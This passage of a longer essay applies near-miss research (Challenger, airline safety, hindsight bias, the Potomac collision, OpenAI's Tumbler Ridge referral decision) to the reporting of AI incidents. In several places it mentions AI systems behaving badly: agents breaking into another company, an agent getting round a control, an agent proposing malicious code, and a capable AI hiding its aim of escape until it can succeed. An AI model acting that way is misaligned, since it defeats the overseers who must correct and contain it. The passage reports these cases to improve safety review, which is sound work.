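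The remaining disagreement is about whether people should also draw conclusions from their own place among everyone who ever lives. In the Doomsday Argument, this reasoning leads to the conclusion that the end of the world is probably near. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, tries to rebut it by defending a version of the principle that people should usually match their beliefs to the known chances. His later paper relies on a similar principle, and he expects that step to be controversial. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online forum post, also defends the uncorrected estimate, though its author worries about missing something because so many clever people accept the anthropic shadow. Thomas's argument seems stronger, at least for simple cases like the eruptions.

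### What turns on the dispute

For nuclear war, the correction would be small because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. If the chance of survival were 90% instead of 10%, 47% of survivors would have a catastrophe with a 50% probability in their past. The short record is a much bigger problem. Even if the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, there would be about a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without one.

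The dispute matters more when the feared outcome is extinction. Suppose an analyst starts with a 1% conditional probability of disaster, held as firmly as if they had watched 100 near-misses, and then records 100 more that end harmlessly. The ordinary update would halve the probability to 0.5%. The analyst can make the same update for extinction if Thomas is right, but should leave the figure at 1% if the shadow argument is right, because nobody could have recorded any other ending.

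On either view, the absence of AI catastrophes so far is not very reassuring, because most of the record comes from much weaker systems. AI also has a selection effect that nuclear false alarms do not. Sunlight reflects off clouds whether or not anyone is ready for it, but a capable AI system that aimed to escape human control might wait until it was likely to succeed. A lack of failed attempts could then mean either that the system had no such aim or that it was waiting.

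### Whether AI will give a warning that people survive

Many people expect governments to act on the largest AI risks only after a disaster that kills some people and frightens the rest. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt development of the most advanced AI, argue against relying on such a disaster to prompt action. The piece is on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

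They argue that early failures will look too minor to alarm anyone, because danger does not grow in proportion to ability. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any human's) tries to escape a small fraction of the time in a contrived laboratory test, rather than destroying a tenth of the planet, and people can say that it was only playing a role. A slightly more competent attempt then seems like old news. They write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots," because a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to shut it down.

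Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably involve a much weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, developers might say that the real problem was misuse, and that they needed to build more powerful AI quickly to defend against the next pandemic.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could learn enough from a warning. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI system misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

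The events of 2026 count against part of this argument. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but it brought in outside investigators and caused widespread alarm, so an early failure does not have to be a catastrophe to get attention. The agents were also capable enough to break into another company, but not to stop that company from locking them out. There may be more such warnings if AI passes slowly through this middle range of capability. The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares becomes much stronger if AI passes through it quickly, or if systems learn to hide their aims before they can act on them.

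Other people who worry about AI accept that there may be no survivable warning, but think this is a reason for leaders to act early. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating an industry, because their own lives were not at stake. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too, so leaders who understood this might treat the risk like that of war with a rival power. Supporters point out that governments recognised the potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. Critics reply that abstract predictions rarely change people's minds, although vivid fictional scenarios might partly substitute for a real disaster.

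The nuclear comparison supports only part of the case for early action. Governments understood the bomb's power from theory, but the United States responded by building it, and the superpowers declared support for complete disarmament only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A leader can believe that a technology could kill everyone and still decide that the safest course is to build it before a rival does.

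## Why events that end well are read as proof of safety

The worst catastrophes would leave nobody to study them, so people who want to prevent one have to learn mostly from near-misses. But people who hear about a near-miss often feel safer afterward. This is sometimes justified, though psychologists have found that it happens even when people can see that luck decided the outcome.

### Good decisions and good results

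A 55-year-old man has a heart condition, and chest pain has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical cases like this one, nearly all in pairs that differed only in how the decision turned out. The students rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the physician an average of 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the physician knew the same things in both cases. Across seven such pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by an average of 0.7 points.

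Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should take the outcome into account when judging. Seven said no, but those seven still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, and all four had favoured the successes.

Twenty students are too few to measure the effect well, and some of them remembered their answer to the first version of a case and repeated it for the second. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online and showed each person only one version. The gap between the ratings for success and failure ranged from 0.77 standard deviations in the weakest patient or physician comparison to 1.1 in the strongest, which is roughly what psychologists call a large effect. The gap was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count.

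The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey gave another 40 students a series of gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome also affected their ratings when he took the $200. They rated that decision at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

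Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence. If we don't know what odds a decision-maker faced, a bad result is some reason to think the odds were poor. Outcomes can also improve later decisions, just as we learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it. AI is much more like that deck than like a roulette wheel, where the odds are known, so a harmless outcome is some evidence about the risk, but it doesn't settle whether the decision was a good one.

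### Near-misses that pass for successes

In a near-miss, a poor decision is often followed by a good result, so people who judge by results will tend to approve of the decision. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure.

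*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011), a later article for managers by the same researchers, describes the scenario. Short of time, the manager of an unmanned spacecraft skips a peer review and doesn't investigate a possible design flaw. In the near-miss version, the flaw causes a problem after launch, but the spacecraft can keep sending data because the sun happens to be in the right position. In the failure version, the sun is in the wrong position and the mission fails. The manager makes the same decisions each time. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, and significantly lower only after the failure.

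Dillon and Tinsley regard this as a lost opportunity, because an organisation that doesn't hold managers accountable for near-misses gives them little reason to change. However, accountability can easily become blame. The management scholar Amy Edmondson, quoted in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, asked executives what share of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy. They usually said 2% to 5%, but admitted that they treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. One way to hold managers accountable with less blame is to review risky decisions on a fixed schedule, including those that ended well.

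In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about an earlier near-miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering that estimate can be reasonable, since a system that survives a scare may be sturdier than it looked. But a manager could leave the estimate unchanged after a near-miss and still take a chance that they would have refused before.

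Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011) describes a later study of hurricanes and floods that included both professional risk experts and the general public. In that study, people who had been through a near-miss, such as a mudslide that missed their house because of where some trees happened to stand, took fewer precautions against the next threat.

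### "Did not occur" and "almost happened"

A near-miss can also frighten people into taking precautions, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports that people who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. The pattern held across levels of expertise and in decisions about household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

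In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, Robin Dillon (writing as Dillon-Merrill) calls the two readings "resilient" and "vulnerable" near-misses. She thinks they mainly change how bad people expect the consequences to be, not how likely they think the event is. If so, a report that gives only a probability may not persuade readers, because the reassuring memory affects how much harm they expect.

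The effect is not universal. Dillon-Merrill describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave. These people had acted on a warning and lost some time and money, whereas people in the experiments had often taken a risk and come to no harm. A false alarm may therefore distort later decisions less than a risk that turns out well.

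In AI, the company that had the near-miss often chooses how to describe it. "Our investigation found no effect on customer data" and "the agents held credentials that could have opened customer data" might both be true of the same break-in. The company will usually prefer the first statement, which its own managers will also read.

### What banks, launch companies and airlines learned

In an experiment, people read about one event and make one choice, but organisations have years to study what went wrong. Field studies suggest that organisations learn from failure, although the evidence that they learn from near-misses is weaker.

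*Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others* (Kim and Miner, 2007) examined whether US banks learned from other institutions' failures and near-failures. Those in a bank's own geographic market improved its chances of survival more than distant ones did, whether the institution in trouble was another bank or a thrift (a savings institution). Learning is not the only possible explanation, because a bank may also gain customers when a local rival closes. Still, the result fits the case of TWA Flight 514, in which news of one airline's near-miss never reached another airline. AI developers are rivals spread over several countries, so they may be slow to learn from one another's near-misses.

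In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and retained the lessons for longer. A record that divides launches only into failures and successes counts a rocket that reached orbit after a seal nearly burst as a success, the category from which organisations learned less.

The statistics behind such findings are open to question. Researchers commonly relate the outcome of each attempt to the numbers of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applies this method to random data in which every attempt has the same 1% chance of failing, so no learning is possible. The method still finds "learning from failure" far more often than it should by chance.

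Part of the reason is that when a launch record is divided into stretches that each end with a failure, the failure always follows the largest number of successes in its stretch. The calculation therefore associates accumulated success with a higher risk of failure and, to offset this, associates accumulated failure with a lower one. An analysis of liver transplant records that avoided this problem found no direct evidence of learning from failure, and under some assumptions it found that one failure made the next more likely. The critique lists the launch study among those that used the common method but does not re-analyse it. Launch organisations may well have learned from their failures, but the published result is weaker evidence of this than it first appears.

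Airlines offer the most direct evidence on near-misses. Pilots or crew make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, according to Peter Madsen in Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). The study he led, *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016), covered 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines learned from a near-miss if it belonged to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before. They may have failed to learn from other near-misses.

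An AI near-miss can easily fail both conditions. Before 2026, few safety teams would have had a category for message boards that AI agents had improvised, and no such board had caused an accident. The airline result suggests that an organisation would probably treat such a board as a curiosity.

Even well-measured near-misses can support opposite conclusions. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives one month of figures from four airports that track aircraft on the ground. No aircraft collided on a taxiway, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision. The rates in the last column are calculated from the counts.

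| Airport | Close calls | Aircraft interactions | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |

Atlanta had the most close calls, but Memphis had by far the highest rate, although that rate is based on only five events. Madsen and colleagues ask whether numbers like Atlanta's show that a collision is coming or that its staff are good at handling aircraft close together. An investigator couldn't tell from the totals and would have to find out whether the pilots in each close call had seen each other.

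### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, with the second as a backup for the first. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but engineers had been finding damage since the shuttle's second flight.

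The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years reconstructing how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had reached the decision to launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called the process the "normalization of deviance". It was a cycle with five steps:

1. Engineers find a sign of danger, such as a part that doesn't behave as its designers intended.
2. They formally acknowledge that the risk may be higher than they thought.
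3. They examine the evidence and run tests.
4. They conclude that the risk is acceptable, and record why.
5. The shuttle flies and comes back.

The safe return then seems to confirm the fourth step, and engineers judge the next case against the damage they have just accepted.

| Flight | What engineers found | Why they accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had worn away about a fifth of the thickness of one primary ring | In tests, a ring with nearly twice as much damage still sealed |
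| February 1984 | Damage to primary rings in two joints | It was within the range of the tests, and calculations suggested that it would limit itself |
| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot behind the primary rings in two joints | The backup rings were there to deal with this |
| April 1985 | One primary ring had burned through, and its backup was damaged too | The backup had held, and a stronger leak test should catch a badly seated ring |

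A damaged O-ring surprised engineers in 1981, but by 1985 they expected damage on some flights and argued about whether it was worse than before. After the April 1985 flight, NASA imposed a formal constraint that should have stopped launches until someone solved the problem, then waived it for every flight that followed.

Vaughan's account is disturbing because hardly anyone in it behaves recklessly. People mostly followed NASA's procedures, ran tests and wrote down their reasons. Not everyone came to see the damage as normal, though. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe and kill people. On the night before the launch, he and his colleagues recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

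That evidence was weak partly because people had looked only at flights with damage. Damage had occurred at both low and high temperatures, so cold did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later added the flights without damage. All four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged rings in these joints, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. The undamaged flights were valuable evidence when compared with the damaged ones, but not when treated as a track record.

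The same thing happens on a smaller scale. In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 crashed through a metal fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, and stopped near a petrol station. The crew had used a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk", which had worked before even though the runway was rather short for a Boeing 737. An AI developer is at similar risk whenever its staff see an agent get round a control and let the work continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2026. If nothing bad follows, they will be less surprised when another agent does it.

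### When reassurance is justified

Some near-misses are evidence that a safeguard works. If a fire door designed to hold back a fire for an hour holds one back for 40 minutes with no sign of strain, the building's owner has good reason to trust it more. If the owner already knew how often fires start, the estimated risk should fall.

The fact that a barrier held is usually weak evidence of how safe it is, and its condition afterwards can be much stronger evidence. Before the man in the earlier example slipped on the stairs and caught the handrail, an inspector might have thought the rail equally likely to be sound or weak. If a sound rail holds for 99% of falling people and a weak one for 80%, the inspector should be only about 55% sure after the fall that the rail is sound.

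The inspector then looks at the bolts. Suppose that a fall pulls them halfway out of the wall in 2% of cases if the rail is sound and in 50% if it is weak. If the bolts have come halfway out, the inspector's confidence that the rail is sound should drop to about 5%. If they haven't moved, it should rise to about 71%. Someone who knew only that the man was unhurt would have almost none of this evidence.

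A safety margin has to be measured against what the designers intended. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the *Challenger* commission, objected when officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because the damage had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. He compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge is still standing, but the beam was not supposed to crack at all, so there is no safety factor. By the same reasoning, the backup rings held as designed, but this was not reassuring because they should not have been needed so often.

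Reassurance about an AI near-miss is reasonable if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Did somebody put the barrier there to stop this kind of event?
- Did the agent really push against it, or did it lose interest or run out of time?
- Did the barrier stop the agent early, with other working barriers still behind it?
- Had the developer expected events of this kind, at about this rate?
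- Will the barrier face a similar model next time?

Suppose an agent tries 50 times to reach the internet during a test. A network filter installed to prevent this blocks every attempt and alerts the staff within a minute, and the logs contain no sign of partial success. The developer can fairly report that the filter worked. If the agent had got out but had no use for the internet, the developer could not credit any barrier for the good outcome. Many real cases fall in between, often because nobody can tell how hard the agent tried.

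### Writing up an AI near-miss

Researchers have tested two remedies fairly directly. One is to describe the event as a disaster that almost happened, as Tinsley and colleagues did. The other is to change what an organisation tells its staff about safety. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (Dillon and colleagues, 2016) examined reports of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions. Staff reported more near-misses when the organisation emphasised safety more and when more was at stake in the project, and the two also worked in combination. In laboratory experiments, each also made people more likely to distinguish a near-miss from a success.

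The rest of the advice below is inferred from the experiments and field studies. Most of the evidence concerns spacecraft, storms and aircraft, so it probably applies only roughly to AI.

1. Get a judgement of the decisions before revealing the outcome. Give a colleague the facts as they stood when staff chose to run the test or let it continue, and ask whether the choice was sound. Asking people to ignore an outcome they already know is much less reliable, since people who think that outcomes shouldn't count are still swayed by them.

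2. Open with what could have happened and what prevented it. Take the malicious change that an agent proposed in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A reassuring summary would be "A maintainer rejected the change, and no harm resulted." A better one is "An agent tried to put malicious code into software that other people use, and failed because a human reviewer refused it." Save "almost" for cases in which few steps remained, and list those steps.

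3. Describe the harm as well as its probability. "A 1% chance of losing control of the model" means little to most readers. Add who would have been affected, for how long, and whether anyone could have reversed it.

4. Compare the event with the original specification, not with the previous event. If the rule was that agents must have no internet access, write that the rule failed, even if this agent did less with its access than the last one. Keep a list of every exception that staff have accepted and the reason they gave, so that a reader can see whether the limit has moved.

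5. Put the event in a named category and connect it to an accident that people already take seriously. Airlines learned from near-misses that met both conditions. An agent that uses a stolen password can go under "unauthorised access", next to human break-ins that did real damage. If no category fits, say so prominently, since that is the kind of event organisations tend to overlook.

6. Include the runs in which nothing happened. They supply the denominator, and a comparison may reveal a condition, such as a faulty prompt or a particular model, that the bad runs share.

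7. State what is at stake in the project, and ask a senior manager to respond with money or time as well as a message. Madsen says that an emphasis on safety takes "not just talking about it, but backing it up", according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The shuttle *Columbia*, which foam debris fatally damaged in 2003, flew during a period when NASA staff were reporting few near-misses.

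8. Give credit to barriers that earned it. If a control stopped the agent early and for the intended reason, say so and attach the evidence. Readers who see only alarming reports will eventually discount them, and engineers need to know which controls to keep.

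## How a disaster changes the reading of earlier events

People tend to count near-misses as successes until a disaster happens, and then they tend to see the same near-misses as obvious warnings. Sometimes investigators have found new evidence, but often people have learned only that the disaster happened.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on this hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a short account of a real but unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave an ending, which was different for each group and true for only one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in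 the account.

| Ending | Estimate by students who knew no ending | Estimate by students who believed this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what really happened) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using four events. Learning of an ending raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

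Part of the rise from 34% to 57% could be reasonable, because a war's outcome is some evidence of how likely that outcome was. But one war should raise an estimate that much only if the student held the original estimate very weakly, as if it were based on only about two earlier wars like it.

In another experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students who knew how an event had ended to ignore the ending, but their estimates of its probability were still 9.2 percentage points too high on average. In a third, 94 students guessed how people who did not know the ending had answered, and knowing an ending raised those guesses by 8.7 points. An inquiry panel that promises to disregard the outcome will therefore probably fail, and will also overrate what the people it is judging could have foreseen.

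The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at an average of 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. An investigator who picks 20 emails out of 20,000 after a disaster may be making the same kind of selection.

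Witnesses have this problem too. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. Inquiries should therefore trust what an engineer wrote at the time over what he or she remembers thinking.

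Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failures, one of them in 2025. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. An inquiry should treat hindsight bias as a likely error to check for, not as an automatic excuse for whoever is under investigation.

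### Fifteen thousand close approaches

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, describes the collision as the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001 (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, NTSB, 2026).

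The helicopter was following a route along the river, under the approach to one of the airport's runways. In a preliminary report in March 2025, the NTSB looked at about 944,000 airline takeoffs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, or about 13 times a day, a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases they had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

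None of the 15,214 earlier encounters had ended in a collision. They seemed to be ordinary traffic at a busy airport, and they looked like warnings only after the crash.

The larger number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NTSB chose its distance limits after the crash, and two aircraft almost a mile apart may both be following the rules, with pilots who can see each other. The 85 closer encounters are stronger evidence. They happened about twice a month, and the fact that none ended in a collision was little reassurance. If 3.5% of such encounters led to a collision, the airport could expect almost one collision a year, but there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through 85 of them safely. The airport's longer history made such a high rate implausible, but the 39 months of data alone could not rule it out.

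The route's layout was also dangerous regardless of how any flight ended. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter flying over the east bank of the river at the maximum permitted height of 200 feet could pass 75 feet below a plane landing on that runway. A small error by either pilot could eliminate that gap. On the night of the crash, the helicopter was above its permitted height, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

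The FAA already held the data investigators used for their counts, which came from its records and from voluntary safety reports. Aviation is unusually good at collecting such reports. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in March 2025 that the FAA could have used the information at any time to spot the trend.

In its final report, the NTSB blames the FAA for putting the route so close to the runway's approach path. According to FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the finding on probable cause also includes the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data, and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The NTSB also criticised the air traffic system for relying too much on "visual separation", in which pilots avoid each other by looking out of the window, to keep traffic moving. Every safe landing before the collision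 would have made that practice look a little more dependable.

Hindsight bias is a poor defence for the FAA's failure to study the 85 encounters, though it would be a good one if the FAA had studied them and made a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong. The FAA had a duty to review the data whatever they showed, and somebody had recommended changes before the crash.

In March 2025 the NTSB called the helicopter route's layout an "intolerable risk" and urged the FAA to keep helicopters off part of the route when planes were using the runway. The FAA went further and closed that stretch to all but urgent missions, such as medical flights. AIN's *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Collision* (2026) reports that the NTSB issued 50 more recommendations to the FAA, the Army and others in January 2026. The FAA could have closed the route in 2024 on the same evidence about its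 layout.

### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) reports that 27 others were wounded.

OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack but had not contacted the police. In a letter to Canadian officials on 26 February, the company said its automated systems had flagged the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's standard at the time for telling the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*.

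A lot of other information has come out since the reviewers saw the conversations in June 2025, and it is easy to judge the reviewers as if they had known all of it.

After police identified the shooter, OpenAI found a second account and gave them the information. In September 2026, *Mother Jones* reported that OpenAI had banned the first account because its user discussed attacking a famous real shopping mall (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Police had also visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026).

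Some of the most damaging claims are still only allegations. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September, alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The husband of the murdered educational assistant alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, partly to protect its reputation and valuation. OpenAI denies that motive and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved in the decision. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites a separate *Wall Street Journal* report that some safety staff had wanted the police to know.

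| Fact or claim | Could the reviewers have used it in June 2025? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about gun violence | Yes | OpenAI acknowledges them |
| Talk of attacking a real mall | Yes, if the report is right | *Mother Jones* reported it |
| Staff advice to tell the police, which leaders rejected | Yes, if it happened | Plaintiffs allege it |
| Earlier police visits and removal of guns | Only if someone had told OpenAI | NPR reported it |
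| Second account | No, because it came after the ban | OpenAI acknowledges it |
| The attack | No | Established |

An inquiry into the June decision should use only the first three rows. The second account matters for the separate question of whether OpenAI was good enough at noticing when banned users came back.

### Apology, lawsuits and a proposed law

In April 2026 Altman apologised publicly, writing that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account. Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "grossly insufficient". OpenAI has made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible, arranged direct contact with the Canadian authorities and worked on detecting repeat offenders. It says it would refer the same account today.

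OpenAI wrote the new criteria knowing about the attack, so they don't prove that the June decision was unreasonable. But the old standard had a weakness that anyone could have pointed out beforehand. Under a strict reading of "imminent", even a reviewer who knew that a user would attack a school in eight months would not have told the police. There is a case for requiring imminence, since distant plans are harder to predict and people often abandon them. But that uncertainty is also a reason to keep watching such a user, or to ask the police what they already know, rather than just close the account.

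British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack. That is possible, but officers would also have had to connect the call with what they knew about the household, and then do something that still made a difference eight months later. Police had visited the home before, so a warning from OpenAI would have reached people who already had reasons to worry. But they had also acted on concerns about the home once already, and the attack still happened. According to NPR, the families make a more cautious claim in their litigation, that the police might have recognised a need to intervene.

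The courts have not decided whether OpenAI is liable. In December the company asked them to dismiss the cases, arguing that it does not have the duty a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026)). A hearing is due on 11 February 2027. On 3 December a federal judge refused to keep all of the shooter's conversations secret, but allowed the parties to withhold passages about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)).

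Canada's government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June 2026. It would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more. It has called for Canada-wide reporting thresholds for AI companies (B.C. government, 2026) and later asked for changes to the Criminal Code. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but he might have meant either this bill or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

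### How many harmless users would a rule refer?

A legislator who wants a reporting threshold has to consider all the accounts that a company flags, not only the one that preceded an attack. In a hypothetical example, one flagged account in 10,000 belongs to somebody who later carries out an attack. A review refers 90% of those accounts to the police, but it also refers 5% of the others.

Out of a million flagged accounts, 100 precede an attack, and the review refers 90 of them to the police. It also refers 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 people who were not going to attack anyone. Although the review sounds accurate, only about one in 560 referrals would involve a future attacker.

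If p is the share of flagged accounts that precede an attack, s is the share of those that the review refers, and f is the share of the others that it refers, then:

False referrals per true referral = (1 − p) × f / (p × s)

This arithmetic is OpenAI's best defence. If thousands of accounts looked like this one in June 2025 and nearly all of their users harmed nobody, the reviewers may have made a reasonable decision that ended terribly. Judging the decision by its result would then be outcome bias, and believing the result was obvious beforehand would be hindsight bias.

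However, 556 false alarms for each true referral may be worth it if the referrals prevent a massacre. Suppose each referral costs $5,000 in police time and in distress to the person referred, and one true referral in five prevents an attack. Preventing one attack would then take about 2,800 referrals and cost about $14 million. US regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so preventing an attack that would kill eight people would be worth at least $80 million.

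The result depends heavily on what happens during the police visits. If one visit in 1,000 led to a death, for example because armed officers frightened a suicidal teenager, 2,800 visits would cause almost three deaths while preventing eight. Some people might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and so never see its advice to get help. A first call from a mental health worker might be much safer than a police visit, and would change the calculation more than a slightly better classifier would.

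A second objection to the defence is that the average flagged account is the wrong comparison. A user who writes a gory short story and one who discusses attacking a real mall may both trigger the same automated filter, but they do not present the same risk. The false-alarm problem shrinks quickly as the signal gets stronger or the review gets more precise:

| Flagged accounts that precede an attack | Harmless accounts wrongly referred | False referrals per true referral |
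|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 556 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 56 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 56 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 5.5 |

If the reports about the mall and the staff's advice are accurate, this account probably belonged in one of the table's lower rows. But if the reviewers picked out an account because its user named a real place, that fact has already been used to place the account in a lower row, and treating it as also making the next review more accurate would count the same evidence twice.

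In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI says that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times, and that over 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. These figures may matter for judging whether the chatbot behaved well, but they are weak evidence of whether the account was unusual, because most messages from a dangerous person can be harmless. Judging that requires comparing the account with other people's, which OpenAI is in the best position to do.

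### A test for inquiries

After a disaster, investigators usually find a moment when somebody could have acted, then propose a rule that would have made them act. Almost any such rule would have worked in the case that inspired it. To find out whether it is a good rule, they should check what it would have required in earlier events that looked the same at the time but ended harmlessly.

Investigators can set a cut-off date just before the decision and list the features that people could see by then. Someone who does not know which case led to the disaster can search older records for events with those features. The investigators then apply the proposed rule to all of these events, count how often it would have triggered, and assess the burden of each response and which other harms it might have prevented.

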